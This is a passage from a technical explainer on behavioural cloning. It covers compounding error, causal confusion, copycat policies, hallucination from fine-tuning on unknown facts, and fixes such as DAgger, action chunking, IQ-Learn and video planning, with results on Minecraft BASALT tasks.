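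Testing a clone in a new world doesn't always cause external shift. The BASALT test seeds produce worlds that no agent has seen, but the same program generated the training worlds. If the recordings cover a wide variety of worlds, a test world will mostly resemble them. A clone trained only on desert villages and tested in a snowy one would face a much larger shift.

In practice the two kinds of shift occur together and are easy to confuse. Suppose new textures make the clone misread the screen now and then, raising its rate of serious mistakes from 0.1% to 0.3% per step. The share of 1,680-step episodes with no serious mistake falls from 19% to 0.6%, even though the clone still acts correctly on 99.7% of steps in familiar kinds of situation. The external shift is small, and compounding error causes most of the drop in performance, but someone looking only at the results might conclude that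 the clone had no idea how to act in the new world.

Separating them requires measuring the clone's errors in four conditions.

| | In situations people reach | In situations the clone reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | Ordinary prediction error | Adds policy-induced shift |
| Changed world | Adds external shift | Adds both |

To measure the bottom-left cell, a researcher needs to record people in the changed world and check how well the clone predicts their actions without letting it act. If it predicts them well but fails when it acts, policy-induced shift is the more likely cause, and examples of recovery should help. If it predicts them badly, it needs demonstrations from the changed world. The right-hand column is harder to measure because somebody has to judge the correct action in places where no demonstrator went. The experiments by Foster and colleagues tested clones in the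 environments where they had collected the demonstrations, so they belong in the top row.

### A clone that can stop

An ordinary clone has to act at every step, even when its demonstrations give no guidance. Its output may not reveal the problem, since a network can assign a high probability to an action in a situation unlike any it trained on. Goel and colleagues propose a selective clone, which can stop instead. In their example, a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads meets a blizzard. An ordinary clone might attempt a normal turn and crash, while a selective one would pull over.

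They assume that the learner has two sets of recordings. One shows the demonstrator in the original environment, with actions. The other shows the same demonstrator in the new environment, but without actions, as in dashcam footage that doesn't record the steering. From these, the learner has to produce a policy and a rule for stopping that meet two requirements:

- Completeness: the policy rarely stops in the original environment.
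- Soundness: in the new environment, the policy's cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the demonstrator's over the same period.

Avoiding harm and satisfying completeness are each trivial without the other, because a policy that never starts can't do any harm and one that never stops satisfies completeness however badly it drives.

The SeqRejectron algorithm begins with all the candidate policies that fit the labelled demonstrations. It picks one to act and a few others as validators. At each step, the clone acts only if the validators all choose the same action as the chosen policy, and it stops at the first disagreement. In a blizzard, for example, one policy that fits all the dry-road data might brake as usual while another brakes much earlier. The recordings don't show which is right, so the car shouldn't rely on either.

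A small number of validators is enough. Suppose we draw 20 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the challenger comes strictly first at most one time in 21, or just under 5%. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this result to any policy in the pool, with recordings from the new environment used to choose the validators. The pool includes the demonstrator's own policy, so the validators will usually stop the clone before it departs from what the demonstrator would have done.

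This number doesn't depend on the length of the episode. The amount of data needed doesn't either, provided that the total penalty for an episode stays bounded and the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation. Handling each step as a separate decision would multiply the data needed by T², which is about 2.8 million for an average waterfall episode. But the ability to stop makes errors harder to reduce. With similar numbers of labelled and unlabelled episodes, halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much for an ordinary clone under the conditions of Foster and colleagues. Variable demonstrators increase the data needed further, since two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these demonstrators, the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total gets too large.

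The biggest practical obstacle is probably getting the second set of recordings. Web videos are an obvious source for Minecraft, but the players in them aren't the people who recorded the demonstrations. Goel and colleagues extend their results to cases where the demonstrators differ between environments, but the guarantees weaken as the demonstrators differ more. If nobody foresaw a change, there may be no recordings at all.

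The soundness requirement also doesn't cover what happens after the clone stops. This is reasonable if a person can take over or if stopping is harmless, but a car that stops in the middle of a motorway is still in danger. In BASALT, an agent that stops because it can't tell where to put the next fence post won't damage the village, but the judges will see an unfinished pen.

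## When the clone learns the wrong cue

A clone can also fail in situations that look familiar, because it has learned to respond to the wrong cue. Suppose two cues always appear together in the recordings, and the demonstrator responds to only one of them. A policy that follows the wrong cue then gives every recorded action the same probability as a policy that follows the right one, so both have the same loss. More recordings of the same kind would not break the tie, and training tends to settle on whichever cue is easier to learn. The difference shows only when one cue appears without the other, which the clone's own behaviour often causes.

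### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two clones that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The first clone can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the clone brakes, and the clone brakes only if the light is on, so it may drive straight at a pedestrian. The second clone has less information and drives better, because it had to learn from the pedestrian. This mistake, in which a policy treats an effect of the demonstrator's action as its cause, is known as causal confusion.

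The recordings contain some evidence that the light is not the cue for braking, because it is still off when the driver starts to brake. But if the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the light is off in only one of the thirty braking frames, and a larger dataset has the same proportion.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the observation also included the previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the clones predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Clones without the extra cue approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the number on its screen had the lower held-out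 loss but played worse.

The wrong cue can also occur naturally. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) in which clones drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Clones that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than clones that didn't, but they covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

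To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues split the observation into separate features and train one network that can act on any subset of them. During training, a random mask hides some features and the network also receives the mask. With 30 features, the number they used for Pong, there are about a billion possible masks. They then search for the best mask in one of two ways:

- They run the policy with different masks and use the total reward of each episode to estimate which features help.
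- They find situations where the masks lead to very different actions, and ask the demonstrator what to do there.

After tens of episodes on the two control tasks, the reward-based search nearly matched the performance of clones without the false cue. Asking the demonstrator helped on those tasks but not on the Atari games.

A hard-to-specify task has no reward to guide this search, but people could compare episodes instead. A few dozen comparisons would be affordable at about $5 each, the price in the 2022 BASALT evaluation. A bigger obstacle is that a Minecraft screen isn't divided into features, and the method did worse when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the features. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which an episode starts, so they don't need rewards or have to question the demonstrator.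 Their method still needs separate features, and they applied it only to two simple control systems.

A false cue is much easier to find if someone already suspects it. A developer can edit the light into a picture of an empty road and check whether the clone brakes. The held-out loss won't reveal the false cue, because the cue works just as well in held-out recordings.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

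Much larger policies still learn shortcuts of this kind. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Developers typically build one by training a pretrained vision-language model on demonstrations. If each scene in the demonstrations nearly always comes with the same instruction, the model can learn to act on the scene and ignore the instruction.

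*APT* (2026) works out how little this costs. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Comparing the best possible policy that ignores the instruction with the best one that uses it,

extra loss from ignoring ℓ = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who has seen the image. Suppose that in one kitchen the instruction is "open the drawer" in 99% of demonstrations and "pick up the mug" in the rest. H(ℓ | v) is then 0.056 nats, so a policy that ignores the instruction loses at most that much. But it will probably open the drawer every time a user asks for the mug.

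The bound shows that using the instruction improves the policy little during training, but it doesn't show that the trained policy will ignore the instruction. *APT* also argues that training favours the policy that uses only the image because that policy is simpler, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the bound.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that studies of these models' internals found that the instruction has weak control when the scene's appearance already determines the behaviour, and also found internal features associated with memorised movements. More data helps only if it adds the missing variation, such as demonstrations of several instructions in the same kitchen. Some developers instead remove the input that causes the problem, for example by hiding the wrist camera's image while the gripper is closed. But removing an input permanently may take away information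 that other tasks need.

The obvious test is to put the robot in a familiar scene and give it an instruction that usually goes with a different scene. If the test set kept the usual pairings, a robot that relied on the scene and ignored the instruction would still get a perfect score.

### Repeating the last action

A driving clone can make a similar mistake with no brake light in view. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained clones in a driving simulator on recordings of a program that knew the positions of all the traffic. The clones saw the car's speed and one image at a time. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicts not accelerating. The clones stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call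 the inertia problem.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" counted the episodes that failed because the car stayed still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, clones trained on 10 hours of driving did better overall than clones trained on 100. The extra hours came from the same town and probably added much more ordinary driving than new situations.

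Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem, because it encouraged the network to use visual cues such as the traffic light. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still never restarted after stopping.

Clones that see several past frames can also infer the previous action. If a driver waits at a light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action is right on 599 of the 600 decisions. On the road, it would repeat its own last action and wait at the light forever. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect this failure when actions rarely change and the policy can infer past actions from what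 it sees.

They looked for it in six simulated tasks with robot-like bodies. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the demonstrator's behaviour and once on the clone's. The clone was more predictable in every task. On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the clone was one-eighth as large as for the demonstrator. Some of this may be harmless, since a clone that averages out its demonstrator's random variation would also be more predictable. But the clone also tended to earn the smallest share of the demonstrator's reward in the tasks with the biggest gaps in predictability. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, some clones never started to move.

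Wen and colleagues propose adding a second network that is trained to recover the previous action from the clone's internal summary of what it sees. The clone is trained to remove information about the previous action from that summary, except where it also helps predict the current action. On Hopper, this more than doubled the clone's reward, from 293 to 683, although its error on held-out demonstrations grew about tenfold. Also limiting the total amount of information in the summary raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. The improvement was not yet significant when the clones worked from images, as a BASALT agent must.

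Hiding past frames from the clone would prevent copying but would improve performance only on some tasks. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which clones did best with only the current frame, and the Grand Theft Auto V clones also drove better without their recent path. In five of the six simulated tasks, however, clones that saw two frames outscored those that saw one, even though they copied.

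The predictability test needs no reward function, so a developer could run it on a BASALT clone after letting it play for a while. The developer could also calculate the loss separately for the steps where the demonstrator switched actions, since a copier does badly there. Large pretrained policies that see past frames meet the same two conditions, so their size alone won't protect them. Copying may also help explain why the early VPT clones were idle far more often than their demonstrators.

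### Knowledge the clone doesn't have

In the examples so far, the right cue was available, but the clone used another. Sometimes the demonstrator acts on something the clone can't observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns to choose each box half the time and to expect the prize in whichever box is opened. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because it treats its own guess as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

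The mistake does more damage over a series of choices. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. Someone watching the expert should update their beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is there because the expert's choice reveals something about θ. When the model made the choice itself, without knowing θ, that factor should be left out. An ordinary clone with memory keeps it, because the expert made every choice in its training data.

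Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the clone tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the clone also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. So the odds double every time the clone plays machine 3 and loses.

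In one run, machine 1 was the best, but the clone played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won only five times in total. The clone settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three such runs. In three runs without the extra factor, the agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six runs are only a demonstration, but the predictions came from an exact model of the expert, so neither a shortage of data nor a small network can explain the failure. Unlimited demonstrations remove policy-induced shift only if the clone can observe everything the demonstrator acted on.

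Something similar could happen in FindCave. If players had explored a world before recording, they would walk straight to a cave. A clone with memory might then set off in a random direction and take its own steady walking as a sign of a cave ahead.

Before deployment, a developer can ask what the demonstrators knew that the clone won't, and then check whether the clone keeps trying after failures for longer than they did. The developer can correct the problem by having the expert say what they would do during the clone's own attempts. Ortega and colleagues considered correcting it from recordings alone an open problem. They expect the effect to be negligible where observations reveal the hidden fact, as a long and specific prompt often does for a language model.

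### Training a language model on facts it doesn't know

A person who writes a demonstration answer for a language model may know the fact or look it up. Fine-tuning uses only the question and the answer, so it may train the model to state specific facts whether or not the model has learned them.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S language model with short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

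The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned them. When it was trained on unknown facts alone until it could recite them all, it correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions it had known best, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. After equally long training on facts it partly knew, it answered 97.5% of them correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table gives their results for a mixture of half known and half unknown questions, converted to shares of all test questions.

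| Training answer for unknown facts | Training length | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The true answer | Until fully learned | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | Until fully learned | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The new answers removed some of the model's correct responses, but also more than half of its wrong ones. The experiment covered one model and only short answers, and removing unknown facts from longer answers would be harder. Even so, Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models took care to align their fine-tuning examples with what the models already knew.

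Later work by Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, suggests a more specific cause. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught a small model the facts for 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which one attribute, such as university, came up only for people it didn't know. Its accuracy on that attribute for the people it did know fell by more than half. A few unknown facts did more harm when every fact of that type in the fine-tuning data was unknown than when the same number were mixed with known facts of that type.

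The model also attended less to the person's name. This looks like another wrong cue. An unknown person's name doesn't help predict their university, so the model may learn to rely on the rest of the question. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell 16.6% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, but only 6.7% on differently worded questions with the same meaning.

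Fine-tuning on known facts at the end of training largely repaired the damage. When these facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in throughout training worked less well. Dang and colleagues also checked their main findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

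These accuracy tests used facts that the model already knew, so they don't show whether it would admit when it doesn't know an answer. A developer can check that by asking about people who don't exist. Katie Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble those it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those responses were confident, the model will tend to answer confidently about invented people too.

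## Methods that keep a clone on course

Recordings of skilled people show few recoveries from mistakes, so a clone that drifts off course has little to imitate. Some methods collect the missing examples, while others make better use of existing recordings, in some cases by letting the agent practise in the environment. All of them learn from what people did and need no hand-written reward.

### DAgger

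DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the clone make its own mistakes and then asks the demonstrator what they would have done. Ross and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Record demonstrations and train a clone on them.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone on the whole set.
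5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the clone that does best on validation.

In step 2, the demonstrator can also control the agent for a random share of the time steps, and this share shrinks every round. Sharing control keeps the first few clones, which make many mistakes, from filling the dataset with situations that later clones will never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the clone acts alone after the first round, often works best.

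Plain cloning has a worst-case cost that grows with T². DAgger's bound, uTε, grows only with T, provided that u stays small. (As before, u is the most that one mistake can cost if the demonstrator then takes over, and ε is the clone's error rate in its own situations.) To see where the bound comes from, let J_k be the expected cost of an episode in which the clone takes the first k actions and the demonstrator takes the rest. J_0 is then the demonstrator's cost, J_T is the clone's, and the gap between them is

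J_T − J_0 = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_T − J_(T−1)).

Each bracket compares two episodes that differ in who acts at a single step. The bracket adds nothing if the clone and the demonstrator choose the same action there, and at most u if they choose differently, because the demonstrator controls everything that follows in both episodes. So each bracket is at most u times the clone's error rate at that step, and the T brackets sum to at most uTε. If a mistake is impossible to recover from, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning.

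DAgger is designed to make ε small in the situations the clone itself reaches. Each new clone is the best fit to all the data so far, so each round changes the clone less as the dataset grows. The situations it reaches therefore increasingly resemble ones the demonstrator has already labelled. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one clone in the series has an error rate close to the lowest that any single candidate policy could achieve on all the situations collected. That lowest rate may still be high if no candidate policy can match the demonstrator, for example because the policies have no memory.

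The proof also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. With u = 20 and a 1,680-step waterfall episode, that could mean tens of thousands of rounds, though in practice people run far fewer. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator, and it beat earlier methods on both.

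Labelling is easy for a program but awkward for a person. At two seconds per image, labelling one 84-second waterfall episode would take 56 minutes. Labelling also differs from playing, in which people hold down a key, sweep the mouse, and adjust the sweep as the view moves instead of deciding separately for each image. A player looking at a frozen image would probably have to guess how far the mouse should move in the next twentieth of a second.

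Recording the player's inputs while they watch the clone play would be quicker, but those inputs would have no effect on the game. A player who wants to turn left and sees the view stay still will probably push the mouse further left, so the recording will show a much bigger turn than they would have made in control.

### Letting a person take over

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the clone, takes over when it goes wrong, and steers it back. HG-DAgger then adds the correction to the training data. The person sees the effect of each action, as in an ordinary demonstration, but records only the parts where the clone needed help. The drawback is that somebody has to watch the clone closely and decide when to step in.

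Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested a semi-automated version on a simulated robot arm that picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. They started with clones trained on 200 demonstrations generated by a scripted program. After each failed attempt, a person marked the moment when someone should have intervened, and the simulator went back to that moment to record a correction. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections. The corrections mostly fixed basic failures, such as missing the hole or not screwing in the leg.

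Some of the clones also got stuck lining up the leg over and over, and the corrections did not fix this. The program that demonstrated the task for these clones sometimes repeated the alignment a hidden number of times before moving on. Its corrections did the same, so they may have reinforced the repetition. A correction helps only if the clone can observe what the corrector is responding to.

A person who takes over has also judged the clone's behaviour bad enough to stop. Training only on the correction discards most of the information in that judgment. The clone learns how to recover from a bad situation but not that the actions leading to it were a mistake.

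Takeovers need no human attention when the demonstrator is a program. For simulated robots and Atari games, Ryu and colleagues let their learner act, picked about one step in ten at random, and had a trained network demonstrate a 20-step recovery from there. They repeated this until they had 3.5 to 13 million steps per task. But the trained networks had learned those tasks from rewards, so this option isn't available for tasks that are hard to specify.

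### Adding noise while people demonstrate

Another way to record recoveries is to push the demonstrator slightly off course. A program adds a small random disturbance to each action before carrying it out, and the demonstrator corrects for the effect. The dataset pairs each state with the action the demonstrator chose, not the disturbed version, so the clone learns the corrections without learning the noise.

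Zhang and colleagues proved in 2025 that this method can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable when left alone. The demonstrator must be able to recover from small disturbances, and the system and the demonstrator's actions must change smoothly. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection and never runs a half-trained clone.

The two-coordinate example of Simchowitz and colleagues shows why adding noise during demonstrations works. In that example, the original demonstrations did not determine whether a clone should multiply its error by −1.4 or by 0.9. If noise pushes the first coordinate to 0.1 during a demonstration, the demonstrator responds with either −0.14 or 0.09, so a single example identifies the correct multiplier. The system also amplifies noise most in the directions where a clone's errors would grow, which helps produce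 the examples the clone needs.

Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting some demonstrations without added noise. In a nonlinear system, random pushes to either side don't cancel out exactly, so the noisy episodes drift away from the demonstrator's normal path. A clone trained only on noisy episodes can learn this drift, no matter how many there are.

In simulation, adding noise helped a two-legged runner about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On a humanoid body, those methods sometimes did worse than plain noise, partly because one of them, DAgger, collected its data from early clones that performed poorly.

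Noise would probably help less in BASALT. Nudging a player's mouse by a few degrees would produce useful examples of correcting aim, but it wouldn't put players in ravines. Random key presses might also spoil the demonstration, for example by placing a block in a wheat field.

### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking changes the policy instead of the data. The policy predicts the next k actions from a single observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy observes and predicts again. Nearly every large robot policy now works this way, and some execute as much as a second of movement between observations. The robot can't respond to changes during a chunk, such as a cup starting to slip.

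Chunking can raise success rates substantially. Lazzati and colleagues compared it with a policy that chooses one action at a time. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, chunking raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task in robomimic, it raised success from 28.0% to 75.2%.

It isn't obvious why acting with less information should help, and recent papers disagree about the main reason.

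#### The stability explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that chunking stops the clone from making its own errors worse by responding to them. Suppose an error shrinks by 10% per step on its own, but triples each time the clone responds to a new observation. If the clone observes at every step, the error is multiplied by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per step and grows rapidly. If it observes once every 11 steps, the error is multiplied by 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94 over those 11 steps and slowly shrinks.

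The chunks don't have to be very long. Even if each response multiplied the error by six instead of three, 18 steps would be enough. But the clone has to carry out the chunk. If it predicts 11 actions but looks again after the first, it doesn't get this protection.

This explanation depends on the system being stable by itself. Many robot arms are stable because the policy only outputs a target position, and a separate fast controller moves the arm there. In an unstable system, an early error in the chunk could grow before the clone received its next observation.

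#### Acting on old observations

To test whether committing to a chunk of actions matters, Lazzati and colleagues replaced chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. The delayed policy did better than chunking on Libero-90. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length or delay for each task.

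| Policy | Libero-90 | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 68.9 | 69.0 | 3.3 | 28.0 |
| Action chunks | 89.2 | 85.4 | 12.6 | 75.2 |
| One fixed delay | 94.0 | 80.8 | 7.9 | 51.6 |
| A random delay at each step | 93.6 | 82.4 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Several chunking policies together | 94.1 | 88.3 | 41.5 | 87.6 |

Past observations may help because people often act on what they saw a moment ago. When opening a drawer, for example, demonstrators pause for several steps after reaching the handle. The current image looks the same throughout the pause, so only an image from before the pause shows when to start pulling. On Libero-90, the image from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current image did.

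An older observation also predates the clone's latest mistakes, so it is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. For a family of smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove that errors can grow by a factor of about 2^T if the policy uses the current state, but at most about (k + 1)^(T/k) if it uses states up to k steps old. With T = 100 and k = 10, these factors are roughly 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Both are far too pessimistic as forecasts, but the second is the same for chunking and for a fixed delay, which suggests that committing to a chunk of actions isn't what slows the growth.

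On Tool Hang, however, a fixed delay was much worse than chunking, so something besides the delay must help chunking there. Lazzati and colleagues think a chunking policy behaves like several policies combined. It learns to predict the same action from the current image, the previous one, and earlier ones, and these predictions have different errors. Choosing a random delay at every step uses all of these predictions without committing to a sequence of actions, and it closed most of the gap. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or beat chunking. Combining several separately trained policies did better still, but it requires training each one.

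These results come from robots that act 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies matched chunking only when the robot committed to about five actions at a time.

#### The demonstrator's memory

Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to memory. Human demonstrators remember what they have already done, while most robot policies receive only the last image or two. Such a policy may line up the table leg and then, with no record of having done so, line it up again. Committing to a longer chunk of actions carries the policy past the point where it would have repeated the step.

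The researchers tested this by changing only the demonstrator. One scripted program used only the current and previous states, which the clone could also see. Clones trained on its demonstrations did best when they looked again after every action. The researchers then gave the script hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignments. Clones of this new script and clones of a human operator both did best with chunks of intermediate length. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between memoryless programs and people.

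Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding error with more demonstrations and with the HG-DAgger corrections. Neither changed the best chunk length much once there were at least 200 demonstrations. If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, reducing it should also have made short chunks best. With only 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the memoryless program did best when it committed to four actions at a time. They made this direct comparison on only one simulated task, the table leg.

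The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even though the demonstrator was a memoryless policy and the clone could see the full state, but they trained on 100 demonstrations or fewer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering the demonstrations may also have contributed. Zhang's demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes may have made its behaviour harder to predict from the current state.

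If lack of memory is the problem, giving the clone more memory should remove the need for chunks. Zeng and colleagues increased the clone's view from 2 images to as many as 20, and the best chunk length fell to one or two actions in most cases. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-memory clones succeeded 93.2% of the time using chunks of fewer than four actions, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory clone, which used chunks of six. With only 200 scripted demonstrations, long-memory clones still did poorly with very short chunks. This fits the warning from Lazzati and colleagues that policies with a full history usually perform very badly, probably because they need much more data. Longer memory also gives a clone more opportunity to copy its own last action.

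Nobody in this dispute tested keyboard-and-mouse play. Memory seems the more likely problem in BASALT, where a player behaves differently before and after pouring the water, and most of the controls are discrete. Half-second chunks would help a clone finish a movement, but they can't help it remember a minute later that it has already built a waterfall.

### Practising with IQ-Learn

DAgger needs a demonstrator available during training, but other methods need only the original recordings and an environment where the agent can practise. They train the agent to make whole episodes resemble the demonstrations, instead of only matching the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. An agent that spends a third of its time in ravines therefore counts as a poor imitation, even if it acts perfectly everywhere the demonstrators went.

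IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a network that gives a number Q(s, a) to each action a in each situation s. The policy and the value of a situation both follow from Q:

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ_b e^Q(s, b)

V(s) = log Σ_b e^Q(s, b).

Q stands for the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Subtracting the value of the next situation, s′, leaves the reward for the current step:

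r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Nobody writes this reward function. Training looks for a Q that gives high rewards to the demonstrated steps relative to the value of the starting situation, with a penalty on large rewards. The penalty also covers steps from the agent's own practice.

Without the penalty, the values cancel along each episode and leave Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals log π(a | s). Maximising that is behavioural cloning. The penalty pushes rewards towards zero on steps unlike anything in the demonstrations. On such a step, Q(s, a) is close to γV(s′), so an action's value is about that of the state it leads to. Suppose the agent is in a ravine that no demonstrator ever entered, and climbing leads to a state whose value is 3 higher than the one it would reach by walking along the bottom. The agent will then climb about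 e³ ≈ 20 times as often as it walks on.

The agent still has to discover the way out during practice. This is practical in Minecraft, where a fall damages no equipment, but expensive or dangerous for a real robot.

The results on BASALT are mixed. The team obsidian came second in 2021 with an IQ-Learn agent, well ahead of the clone. But the agent also had a memory, which the clone lacked, so its lead can't be attributed to IQ-Learn alone. KAIROS used a method based on IQ-Learn in 2022. When Ryu and colleagues scored that agent against fixed criteria, it found a cave in 27% of attempts and never completed a waterfall, the same results as the clone.

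### Replaying similar moments

UniTeam's agent, which placed second in 2022, barely needed a trained policy. It used the pretrained VPT model to find recorded moments similar to its current situation, then replayed what the players had done. This is action chunking with very long chunks, up to 6.4 seconds compared with the usual second or less for robots. Adding a new demonstration to the collection is enough for the agent to learn from it.

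Under the fixed criteria, UniTeam found a cave in 64% of attempts, more than twice the clone's rate, but it never completed a waterfall. A search always returns the closest recorded moment, even when nothing in the collection is close. The same actions can also have different results in a new place. A player who pours water and walks ten steps back may get a good view, but an agent that copies those steps on a different mountain may fall off before its next search.

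### Planning from wherever the agent is

Mirror, which Ryu and colleagues published in October 2026, separates what should happen next from which keys to press. It has two parts:

- A video planner looks at what the agent has seen and generates a short video of what a demonstrator's screen would show next.
- A video-to-action model estimates which actions would turn the current screen into the planned one. This is an inverse dynamics model, like the one Baker and colleagues used to label web videos.

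Ryu and colleagues started with a general 14-billion-parameter video model, trained it on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft video, and then trained a separate copy on each task's BASALT demonstrations. The planner used only the images. The video-to-action model learned the controls from scratch through five hours of its own play.

During that play, the agent tries to follow the planner's video. At first it presses the wrong keys and gets a different result, but the attempt is still a correct training example because it shows which keys produced the screen that followed. As the model improves, the agent follows the plans further and collects examples from later in the task. Random noise in its actions helps it get past new obstacles. For example, the planner's videos may keep showing a block breaking until the agent happens to hold down the right button, and the model can then learn from that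 success.

Each new plan starts from the screen the agent actually sees, not from where an earlier plan expected it to be. Ryu and colleagues write that errors therefore do not compound. This seems too strong, because an ordinary clone also acts on the current screen, and its errors still compound. The planner learned from human video, so it can do just as badly in situations people rarely reach. Ryu and colleagues report this problem in a longer task, where the agent had to obtain a diamond. An imperfect agent often reached such situations, and the planner couldn't always find a way out.

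Mirror's video-to-action model trains in the situations the agent reaches, so that part of the system has much less policy-induced shift. The planner can also draw on a large amount of video, in which ordinary players make mistakes and recover from them.

Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with the 2022 agents under their fixed criteria. They also tried a version with a video-to-action model trained on players' recorded actions.

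| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, without action labels | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with action labels | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (scripts) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror's results on the first two tasks are the best of any learned agent in the comparison, but there were only eleven test worlds, so the 91% and 82% differ by one cave. On MakeWaterfall, Mirror without labels succeeded four times and the clone never did. If two equally good agents had four successes between them in 22 attempts, one agent would have all four about 9% of the time. The advantage over the clone in FindCave, nine caves to three, is less likely to be luck.

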